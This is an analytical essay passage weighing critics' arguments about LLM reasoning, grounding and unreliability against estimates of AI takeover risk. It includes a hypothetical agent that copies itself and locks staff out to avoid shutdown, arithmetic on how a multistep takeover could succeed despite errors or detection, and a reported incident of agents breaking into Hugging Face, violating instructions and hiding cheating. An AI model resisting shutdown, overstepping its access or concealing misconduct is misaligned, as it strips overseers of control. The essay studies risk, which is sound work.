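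The evidence that LLMs fail unpredictably is much stronger. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof, which had ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models confidently gave proofs for all ten, but only two held up. The models have improved a great deal since then, but they still fail often. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 372 families of results after trying one model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore presumably failed on most of them. According to *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026), about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

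Models also struggle with open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July study in which researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but these failures matter more for timelines than failing a puzzle does, because an AI system has to do this kind of research before it can design its successor.

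Models also struggled with games that were new to them, at least in the first half of the year. Epoch AI had three leading models play a cooperative card game with 21 objectives, of which an expert human completed about 20. All three scored far lower, and a detailed strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Machine Heart reports that people solved all 135 of the small game worlds in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Companies have since released stronger models, and given what happened on FrontierMath, these scores may well be out of date.

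### How the critics have restated the claim

Marcus still thinks reasoning is a central weakness. His *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, from February 2026, cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that catalogs many kinds of reasoning failure. In April he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, "genuinely impressive" but added that it makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted. The evidence from research tasks supports this claim about reliability.

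By November he was also arguing about where the improvements had come from. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) describes an interview in which he said that nobody merely enlarges LLMs anymore. He said that companies have surrounded them with conventional programming since late 2023 but kept quiet about it, partly from pride and partly because investors like a simple story. He calls the combination *neurosymbolic AI*. A neural network recognizes patterns, and explicit rules like those in ordinary software help with planning and reasoning. He has recommended such hybrids for decades.

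Some evidence supports him. In April he cited a Tufts University study in which robots had to solve a small Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a hybrid system succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best system without a symbolic planner. The hybrid also succeeded 78% of the time on a four-block version that was new to it, where the others failed completely. Infobae points to Claude Code, whose source code Anthropic published by accident in March. The code had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. That figure shows how much work the infrastructure took to write, but not how much of the reasoning happens there.

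The mathematical results are harder for Marcus to explain in this way. Newport thought the Erdős result was technically newsworthy mainly because a model had managed it without the intricate supporting software that earlier systems needed. In August OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open mathematics problems, one of them by showing that certain exotic groups exist. thezvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models then proved that these groups exist in their ordinary chat interfaces. Models came up with these proofs, although conventional software checked many of them.

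Even if Marcus is right, his doubt about language models supports a long timeline less than it used to. In 2022, someone who shared his views could reasonably expect a delay because the industry was neglecting an ingredient that advanced AI would need. He now says that everyone is using it. He could answer that the present hybrids are crude, and in April he called the neurosymbolic approach "just a starting point," since the Tufts system could do only the task it was built for. That would be a good reason to expect more delay, but a different one from the failures of LLMs by themselves.

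### From unreliable reasoning to distant AI

LeCun has described LLMs as an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. In December 2025, Marcus was milder, calling them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*). On either view, better LLMs don't bring advanced AI much closer. But to conclude from LLMs' unreliable reasoning that advanced AI is distant, one must also assume that neither more training nor added tools and checkers will fix the fault, and that no other method will arrive soon.

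In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues found some direct evidence that more training wouldn't help. They trained a small model on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, and it got slightly better at those but worse at problems with two extra clauses. They concluded that more training data would not improve reasoning. But developers have other ways to train a model, such as rewarding it for answers that a program can verify. That method had already produced large gains in reasoning by early 2025. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 10% to 88% within months.

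Reliability has improved on longer tasks too. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports estimates by the evaluation group METR of how long a task models can complete half the time, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. The figure grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. A 50% success rate is not reliable, but the best model of early 2026 presumably completes 40-minute tasks much more often than the best model of 2024, which completed half of them.

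Anyone who still expects training to stop working has to explain why it will stop now. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting further progress ever since GPT-2. The best available explanation is that training on verifiable answers requires answers that a program can check, which are plentiful in mathematics but much rarer in open-ended research. The results so far fit that pattern, so the premise remains plausible for research even though it has failed for mathematics.

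Checkers deal with unreliability in another way, by catching errors after the model has made them. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten. In 30 independent attempts, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one, and the proof checker Lean will reject the failures. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that lacks the key idea may lack it every time, but checking repeated attempts can still raise the chance of getting a correct proof. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* says she would never trust a proof from an LLM that she couldn't verify herself. She recommends proof-checking software as the remedy, and she and her colleagues also want it for their own proofs.

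Shojaee and colleagues deliberately kept tools out of their experiment. They compared a model that uses software to a student who wants a computer to do the integrals in an exam meant to test understanding. Excluding tools is a fair way to study reasoning, but the results are a poor guide to what AI will do, because models outside such tests will be allowed to write a program that solves the problem.

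However, Lean confirms only that a formal proof is valid, not that it matches the paper people read. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof contain different arguments, although Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. Most work has no equivalent of Lean. An AI researcher can test a new training method by running it, but each run takes time and money, and someone has to think of a method worth testing. The agents in the July study had a budget for experiments, and the researchers who wrote the papers still rejected what the agents produced. Tools have largely solved the problem of wrong proofs but have helped much less with weak ideas.

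The premise that no other method will arrive soon is harder for Marcus and LeCun to defend, since each is promoting one. LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict how an action will change the world, which lets it plan. He told an audience at Davos in January that world models would be the next AI revolution, according to Fortune (2026). His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March to build them.

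He does have an argument for expecting delay. Brown University (2026) quotes him as calling the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS," and hundreds of billions of dollars depend on that bet. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he said in a lecture in Paris on September 16 that fear of falling behind keeps every big American and Chinese company on the dominant approach. If most of the money is going to the wrong method, the right one will take longer to develop. But LLMs may also speed up the search for a method to replace them. The agents in the July study had poor research ideas but did all the engineering, and a human researcher with better ideas could use such agents to work on world models.

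The conclusion also depends on how sure a critic is that all three premises hold together. If a critic is 90% sure of each for the next ten years and treats them as independent, there is a 73% chance that all three hold and a 27% chance that at least one fails. The chance of advanced AI in that period could be lower than 27%, because it might take longer for other reasons, such as the difficulty of acting in the physical world. But for this argument alone to keep the chance of advanced AI down to 2%, the figure that the invented forecaster Clara gave for 2100, a critic would have to be more than 99% sure of each premise.

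### The dates the critics give

LeCun's most recent date is only a lower bound. In Paris he said that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge eventually, but not within the next three years, which means not before September 2029. That conflicts with most of Coxon's timetable, which runs to the end of the decade, but is compatible with about the last seven of Hubinger's ten years. In the same lecture LeCun said that only an AI superior to humans could pose the dangers that Amodei warns of. Alliancy's reporter drew the natural conclusion that the systems to worry about would then be the ones LeCun wants to build.

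The plans of LeCun's company, AMI Labs, suggest a somewhat later date. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, says LeCun has indicated that AMI Labs may have no product for about five years. FutureSearch expects a first public release around May 2028 and gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028. A first product could still be a long way from human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has a much higher opinion of LLMs, said at Davos that human-level AI was five to ten years away. In his public statements, LeCun doesn't clearly put it later than that.

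Marcus's timeline is harder to determine. His April article repeats a passage from 2025 in which he expects LLMs to remain useful for at least "the next decade," but that isn't his estimate for AGI. In September he wrote that he didn't believe machines were trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon," which is a statement about their motives, not about timing. He expects superintelligence eventually but hasn't said when, so his timeline could differ from Coxon's by five years or by fifty.

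## The claim that language models do not grasp meaning

A proof checker can confirm that an LLM's proof is valid, but not that the LLM understood it. Emily Bender doubts that LLMs understand, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute her view as they do the claim that LLMs can't reason at all. Whether a lack of understanding would make LLMs safer depends on how much a machine has to understand before it can do serious harm.

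### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word would lead only to more Chinese words, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round. He thought that an adult who already spoke another language might just manage it, as cryptologists sometimes do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. But he thought that someone learning a first language this way would never find out what the words meant.

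*Grounding* is the connection between words and the things or situations they are about. The AI programs of the time manipulated symbols purely by their shape. Harnad argued that these symbols, like the words in a book, had meaning only for the people who interpreted them. He proposed tying a basic set of words to the senses. A system would store copies of what its sensors picked up, learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys, and attach the word "horse" to whatever had those features. It could then learn other words by description, much as a child who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by being told it is a striped horse.

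Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features. LLMs are neural networks, but an LLM that learns only from text has no senses through which to learn those features. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) concluded that ChatGPT doesn't understand, but he admitted that nobody knows how it does so much without understanding.

### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), made a similar argument about LLMs with a story about an octopus. The paper followed a long debate on Twitter in 2018, which Julian Michael recounts in the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*.

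Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

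Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B used to answer with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what she means, and A would have noticed the deception if the bear hadn't eaten her. GPT-2, an early LLM, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in the same emergency.

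Their argument has two premises. The first is that meaning relates language to something outside it. They define an expression's meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and such intentions are about things like a window the speaker wants opened. The second is that text alone, which they call form, doesn't contain enough information to learn that relation. It follows that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, however capable it is and however much text it is given.

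Bender and Koller make the octopus hyper-intelligent because they think the problem lies in the material it can learn from. Bender has also made this point with an example about the National Library of Thailand, which the blog post *trip to library* (2025) reproduces. She asks readers who know no Thai to imagine having free access to every book in the library except those with illustrations.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They argued that people keep saying new things, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This prediction has held up poorly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out that LLMs already gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. LLMs have read far more than the chat of two castaways, but Bender and Koller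 had said that the amount of text made no difference.

Good answers are weaker evidence against the argument about missing information. In 2020 researchers were building translation systems that learned from separate texts in two languages, without paired translations. Bender and Koller acknowledged that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as ordinary ones. But they suggested that this accuracy could instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. A critic can say the same about any other task that an LLM masters.

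### How a model might refer to the world

The simplest reply is that Bender and Koller's octopus argument covers systems trained only to predict text, while developers now also train chatbots on images, people's ratings of their answers, and automated checks of those answers. The blog post *polly wants a better argument* contends that the argument hasn't applied to any major model since 2023, even if its premises are true.

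Bender and Koller wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with grounding data. In one of their examples, a model that had seen English text and photographs, but nothing linking the two, couldn't say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Models that learn from pictures paired with captions can answer questions about pictures, as one would expect from their argument. The argument therefore shows at most that a model doesn't learn meaning during pretraining on text, which doesn't establish that Claude or ChatGPT fails to grasp meaning in 2026.

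Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text can be enough. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, here applied to the word "dog."

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
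| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a database |

They consider referential grounding the most basic, because the other four only connect one representation to another. On their account, a model's internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

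Their example for the first condition is enriched uranium. Few people have been near it, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. LLMs learn from the same kind of testimony. The second condition is harder for an LLM to meet, because pretraining rewards it for predicting words and not for being right about uranium. But developers then train chatbots on human ratings that favor accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states in the model survive this training because they track uranium and so help it answer accurately. Their function is then to track uranium, and they can fail at it, so a wrong answer is a mistake about the world as well as an unlikely string of words.

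This argument has a gap because raters can reward only what they believe is true. Training might therefore select states that track people's opinions about uranium rather than facts about it. The gap is smaller when the reward comes from running a program or checking a proof, because a widely believed mistake then gets no reward.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of the paper, keeps both conditions. In a post about it, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough by itself. Researchers have trained models only to predict legal moves in a board game and found that the models track the board position, which affects the moves they predict.

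Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think that adding a camera would settle whether a model grasps meaning. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would have ample sensorimotor grounding, but like an LLM, its only connection to the world would be through records of people's lives. They think the answer depends on whether training selects a model's internal states because they carry information that guides successful behavior. Some new robotics models may meet this condition, they think, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, and the robot's own posture and movements.

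Some critics don't accept that any such training history could be enough. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) describes grounding as something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer's reading also correlates with temperature, and nobody thinks a thermometer understands temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree with much of this, since they claim that some states of an LLM are about things in the world but say explicitly that this doesn't entail understanding or a mind.

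### Whether use is enough for meaning

Other defenders of LLMs deny that every word needs a link to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People can't see or touch justice or a prime number, and they learn such words mostly from other words. An LLM can learn the same relations from text.

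Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that illustrates how much information those relations can contain. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few color words with the numerical codes computers use for them, then asked it for the codes of other color words. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its representations of color words were arranged much as the colors themselves are. But the same pattern of relations can fit many things besides the one it came from. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that such patterns can contribute to reference but can't establish it alone, except perhaps for words like "and" and "or."

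Bender and Koller considered the slogan "meaning is use," often attributed to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. They answered that "use" means using language in the real world to convey intentions to real people, which is different from how often words occur together in a collection of text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that LLMs learn patterns in what people say about the world and can never check the world itself to see whether a sentence is true.

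The second answer is less convincing for agents. An agent that writes "this program sorts the list" can run the program and find out that it doesn't. The error message it gets back is text, but that text depends on what the program did, and nobody had to describe the program's behavior first. The agent has checked its sentence against something other than what people have said, at least inside a computer.

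Researchers were split well before agents became common. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. Part of the disagreement is over what would count as evidence. In a debate reported in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its users make sense of it. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, thought that people could judge understanding only by probing a system to see how deep it goes.

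The case that current models refer to some things outside language looks fairly good, especially for code and for robots that learn from their own actions. Whether they understand those things depends much more on what "understand" means.

### A capable system that understands nothing

Bender's claim is about a kind of system, so someone who accepts it could expect advanced AI in 2029 or in 2300. A long timeline follows only if we also assume that advanced AI requires understanding and that developers won't soon find a way to provide it. Bender and Koller suggested looking for a way by combining text with photographs or with records of people interacting, which they called an exciting avenue of research. They also thought that LLMs might become important components of a system that does understand.

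The claim might instead be a reason to think that AI would be harmless when it arrived. To test this, imagine an agent in 2035 that runs a company's computer network. It plans months ahead, writes its own software, negotiates with suppliers by email and recovers from its mistakes. Assume that it understands nothing in Bender's sense, so words like "server" and "shutdown" are only patterns to it. Its instructions are to keep the service running. It works out that the staff might switch it off, so it copies itself to computers elsewhere and locks the staff out.

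If the agent locks the staff out, they have the same problem whether or not "shutdown" means anything to it. Chess programs already beat people without understanding what a king is. Harnad divides understanding into the ability to do things with language, which he thinks GPT-4 has to an astounding extent, and what it feels like to understand, which he thinks it lacks. The agent needs only the first to lock the staff out.

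Bender could reply that such an agent is impossible because planning in the real world requires a mapping from words to things. The octopus couldn't advise A about her sticks because it had no such mapping. This is reasonable, but it amounts to the incapacity premise, and capable agents would be evidence against it. Or she could say that planning turns out not to require understanding, as she and Koller said of translation. In that case a lack of understanding wouldn't stop the agent from planning a takeover. With either reply, failing to grasp meaning isn't by itself a reason for a low estimate.

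A capable system might be more dangerous because it understands less. The octopus approved a catapult it couldn't picture, and A had no reason to distrust the advice. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of an LLM's states are partly "alien," tracking features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. If a model's nearest equivalent of "harm" left out some of what people mean by the word, the model could follow an instruction to avoid harm and still cause a lot of it.

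### From no understanding to no goals

There is another route from Bender's claim to a low estimate, which goes through the no-motive premise. It runs roughly as follows:

1. LLMs don't grasp the meaning of what they write.
2. A system that grasps no meaning can't intend to communicate anything.
3. A system with no such intentions has no goals of its own.
4. A system with no goals of its own won't try to gain control.

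Bender doesn't need this argument, since she regards talk of extinction as fiction. But it is a natural way to conclude that a "stochastic parrot" is harmless, and some of its steps are much stronger than others.

The step from meaning to communicative intentions holds almost by definition, because Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of such intentions. But Bender makes a weaker claim than the argument requires. In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender (2024) told an audience of language scientists that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity" for communicative intent, and that some language systems have none.

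The step from lacking communicative intentions to lacking goals is much weaker, because wanting to tell somebody something is only one kind of goal. A cat can stalk a bird without being able to say or understand a sentence about birds. The octopus is an even better example, since it wants company and so cuts a cable, takes over the only channel between two people and impersonates one of them, all without understanding English. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an octopus is an organism with motivation, which LLMs lack, so the story is no evidence that LLMs have goals. But if LLMs have none, the reason must be something other than their failure to grasp English.

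Cojocariu ties meaning to having concerns, so on his view an LLM's words aren't grounded if nothing matters to it. The argument needs the reverse inference, from a lack of meaning to a lack of concerns. His view doesn't support that inference, because a creature could have concerns and still lack whatever else meaning requires. To use his view, a critic would first have to show that nothing matters to LLMs, and after that the point about meaning would add nothing.

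The last step depends on what counts as a goal. If having a goal requires wanting something, or feeling that it matters, LLMs may well have none. The usual reply is that goal-directed behavior is enough for danger. Harnad's paper has an example that illustrates this, though he used it to make a point about symbols. People can describe a thermostat as following a rule to turn on the furnace below 70 degrees. No such rule is written inside the thermostat, but it behaves in accordance with the rule, and the room still gets warm. Similarly, a system that regularly acted to prevent its own shutdown would be hard to shut down, whether or not it wanted to survive.

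A critic can fairly answer that a thermostat is also easy to defeat, since holding a match under it will leave the room cold. A takeover would require behavior that kept heading toward the same result when people got in the way, across many situations the designers hadn't foreseen. That requirement is a better reason for doubt than the absence of meaning, and researchers can test whether an agent meets it by putting obstacles in its way and seeing whether it finds another route. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some of this persistence, though LeCun attributes it to their instructions. If he is right, they had no goals of their own in the sense that the no-motive premise requires, but they still behaved in a goal-directed way.

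Being almost sure that language models don't grasp meaning doesn't lower a risk estimate much if the later steps of the argument are doubtful. Farid, another invented forecaster, would put the chance of an AI takeover at 20% if he set Bender's claim aside. He is 95% sure that the systems in question will understand nothing, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that, without understanding, they would have no dangerous goals. The chance that he can dismiss the risk is therefore 47.5%, and his estimate falls from 20% to 10.5%. To lower it to 1%, he would have to be certain that systems without understanding have no dangerous goals.

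### Lacking meaning and lacking a world model

LeCun and Bender both argue that text leaves something out, and both point to what children learn by other means. But LeCun's complaint that LLMs have no model of the physical world is a claim about performance. A system without such a model should make mistakes that an observer can count, such as failing to predict that a glass pushed off a table will fall.

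Either of these two claims could be true without the other. The imaginary network that learns from lifelong recordings would be extremely good at predicting what people see and feel next, so it would have much of what LeCun wants. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless deny that this alone would make its states refer to anything. Conversely, a person can refer to enriched uranium without being able to predict how it behaves. The models that track a board game's position from lists of moves are weak evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's claim, since they seem to have learned a simple world model from sequences of symbols. But a game board has few squares and exact rules, so this is little evidence that models could learn about kitchens or roads in the same way.

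The two claims also support different premises. If LLMs can't predict the results of physical actions, that supports the incapacity premise and perhaps the distant-arrival premise. That inability would protect less against plans an AI could carry out entirely through computers, where it would deal mostly with text and code.

LeCun's claim can turn out to be false. If a robot controlled by an LLM could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen, find the cups and make tea without breaking anything, he would have to give up at least part of it. Cojocariu could accept that the robot had done all this and still deny that "cup" meant anything to it.

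## The argument that unreliable systems cannot take over

A robot that keeps dropping cups gives a critic a more direct argument for a low estimate than a robot that may not know what "cup" means. The argument is the incapacity premise worked out in detail. It concerns only how often a system fails, so it applies whether or not the system reasons or understands:

1. A takeover would take many steps.
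2. The system makes an error on some fraction of its steps.
3. It doesn't repair those errors.
4. One visible failure ends the attempt, because people notice it and respond.
5. So an attempted takeover would almost certainly fail.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun made the best-known version of the arithmetic popular in talks he gave in 2023. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each new token builds on the earlier ones. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

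P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun said that the probability of an answer being correct falls exponentially as the answer gets longer, and that only a major redesign could fix this. He was explaining why chatbots say false things, but the same calculation applies to any series of actions in which every step must succeed.

Suppose a takeover needs 500 steps and the system gets 1% of its steps wrong. Its chance of completing all 500 without an error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it repairs nine in ten of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors drops to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to about 61%. Reducing the number of steps to 50, with no repairs, would have the same effect.

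| Steps | 1% unrepaired errors | 0.1% unrepaired errors | 0.01% unrepaired errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |

The result depends almost entirely on the expected number of unrepaired errors, which is the number of steps multiplied by the error rate. A plan with five expected errors will almost certainly fail, while one with half an expected error will probably work. Nobody knows the number of steps or the error rate for a takeover, and a tenfold mistake in either is enough to turn the first case into the second. The formula can't support a risk estimate near zero without evidence about real error rates.

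The formula with a 1% error rate is clearly wrong as a description of chatbots. It implies that a 500-token answer, about a page of text, would be correct less than once in a hundred tries. Real models do far better, partly because their error rate per token is much lower and partly because a wrong token often doesn't ruin the answer. The formula treats the first wrong token as final, but a model that reasons in steps can notice a mistake and redo the passage. The formula also wouldn't be a reason to think that LeCun's world models, if they work, couldn't take over.

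### Errors that nobody points out

To repair an error, a system must first detect it. This is easy in programming, because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test. But a takeover would also include steps that produce no error message. An agent that misjudges whether an engineer has become suspicious might not detect the mistake until it loses access.

Suppose that 400 of the 500 steps give quick feedback, which lets the system repair 99% of its errors on them, and that the other 100 give none, so it repairs no errors there. If it has a 1% chance of error on each step, it has a 96% chance of getting through the 400 and a 37% chance of getting through the 100, or about 35% overall. The steps without feedback account for almost all of its chance of failing. A critic who wants to defend the third premise should therefore focus more on poor judgment than on slips in arithmetic.

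Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes recent evidence of poor judgment in models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is the shortage of answers that a program can check, which also holds back training for open-ended research. Nobody can check automatically whether a plan to deceive a whole company would work, although a developer could simulate parts of it.

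### A hundred attempts

A system that fails 99.3% of the time might still succeed if it could keep trying. If it made 100 independent attempts at the original 500-step plan, with no repairs, the chance of at least one success would be about 48%. Companies run many copies of a model at once, so 100 attempts is plausible.

But the attempts wouldn't be independent, any more than repeated attempts at a proof are. The first failure may also lead investigators to read the agent's logs, shut down the other copies and warn other companies what to look for. Suppose the attempts come one after another, and each failure has some fixed chance of provoking a response that prevents all later attempts.

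| Chance that a failed attempt ends the series | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 0.7% |

This supports the critics' argument. The response can be very effective without being certain to work each time, because the system needs a long series of attempts, and even a 10% chance of being stopped at each one will usually end the series early. The system could avoid this by making all its attempts at once, but 100 simultaneous attempts would be much easier to notice.

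### The Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to a test of how people respond came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, people usually see the agents in such incidents either as fast-improving, independent intelligences that could cause a catastrophe or as overhyped business software run by companies that are bad at programming and security. The essay accepts part of each reading. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but says they violated instructions and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

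LeCun prefers the second reading. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. LeCun also claimed that the agents did exactly what people had asked. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that they violated instructions, unless he was referring only to the goal they were given and not to the limits on how to pursue it.

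The argument from unreliability assumes that people will notice an agent's failures and respond well. If LeCun is right that people at the labs are not very good at this, the argument is weaker. In a badly built sandbox, an agent's mistakes may not stop it. The incident shows that agents with well-known weaknesses can do real harm to a company. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because breaking into one company is far easier than controlling humanity, and people discovered the break-in.

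The response was real but limited. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the incident surprised OpenAI, which announced about a month later, on August 18, that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown after several hacking incidents involving agents. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it.

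None of this would end the series in the table's sense, which would require stopping every comparable agent at every company. A failed attempt to seize power would presumably bring a much stronger response if people recognized it as one. But engineers might mistake it for a bug or a flaw in the sandbox, repair the fault, and restart the agent. The next attempt would then be harder but still possible.

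### Whether a takeover needs a long secret plan

The first premise assumes that the system has to take every step itself, and the fourth assumes that it has to hide. Neither assumption holds if people give the system power because it is useful. The millions of human-level systems that Cappelen and colleagues imagine needn't have seized any of their power, since companies and governments might have installed them one at a time for ordinary reasons.

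AI companies already have a strong incentive to do this in their research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. These are informal estimates from polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Human researchers also remain in charge. But a company whose staff believe these estimates has an obvious reason to give its models more access.

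On this route, people would do much of the repairing. When a model makes a mistake at work, its developer tries to fix it and sells a better version the next year. If 450 of the 500 steps toward control are work that people requested and checked, the system must take only 50 against their wishes. With a 1% error rate per step and no repairs, it has a 61% chance of completing those 50 steps.

A critic can reasonably reply that people hand over power gradually because they want to see how a system behaves first, so a secretly hostile system would have to behave well the whole time. It could give itself away on any working day. If each of those days counts as a step, the secret part of the plan might be longer than 500 steps, not shorter, and an unreliable system would be especially bad at getting through them. But this reply fails if the system has nothing to hide until late in the process.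 Its goals might conflict with people's only after it gets new powers, new instructions or further training.

Willingly giving a system control over a power grid isn't a takeover, but it would become one if people wanted the grid back and couldn't get it. The system would then need to complete only the steps required to resist removal, and there could be few of those if nobody still knew how to run the grid without it. It's unclear whether people would give that much control to an unreliable system, but if they did, it could cause a lot of harm without taking over.

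### How METR measures reliability on long tasks

METR publishes the most widely used measurements of how reliability changes with the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, roughly

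P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task's length for a person and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The letter h stands for the *50% time horizon*, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. Neither is the time the agent itself takes, since agents usually work several times faster than people.

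GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to a forum comment by tdko, its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the previous best models. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore made GPT-5's horizon less than a fifth as long.

These two figures let us check LeCun's formula against real agents. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, not 25. A constant rate would also imply that GPT-5 completes only about 0.1% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, while METR's curve puts that at about 13%. GPT-5 is therefore less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on long ones, than a constant error rate would predict.

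The reason seems to be that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have solved about 98% of these tasks at least once in six tries. Repeating an attempt therefore helps less than the calculation with 100 attempts suggests. The number of steps a takeover would need may also matter less than whether any of them is something the system can't do.

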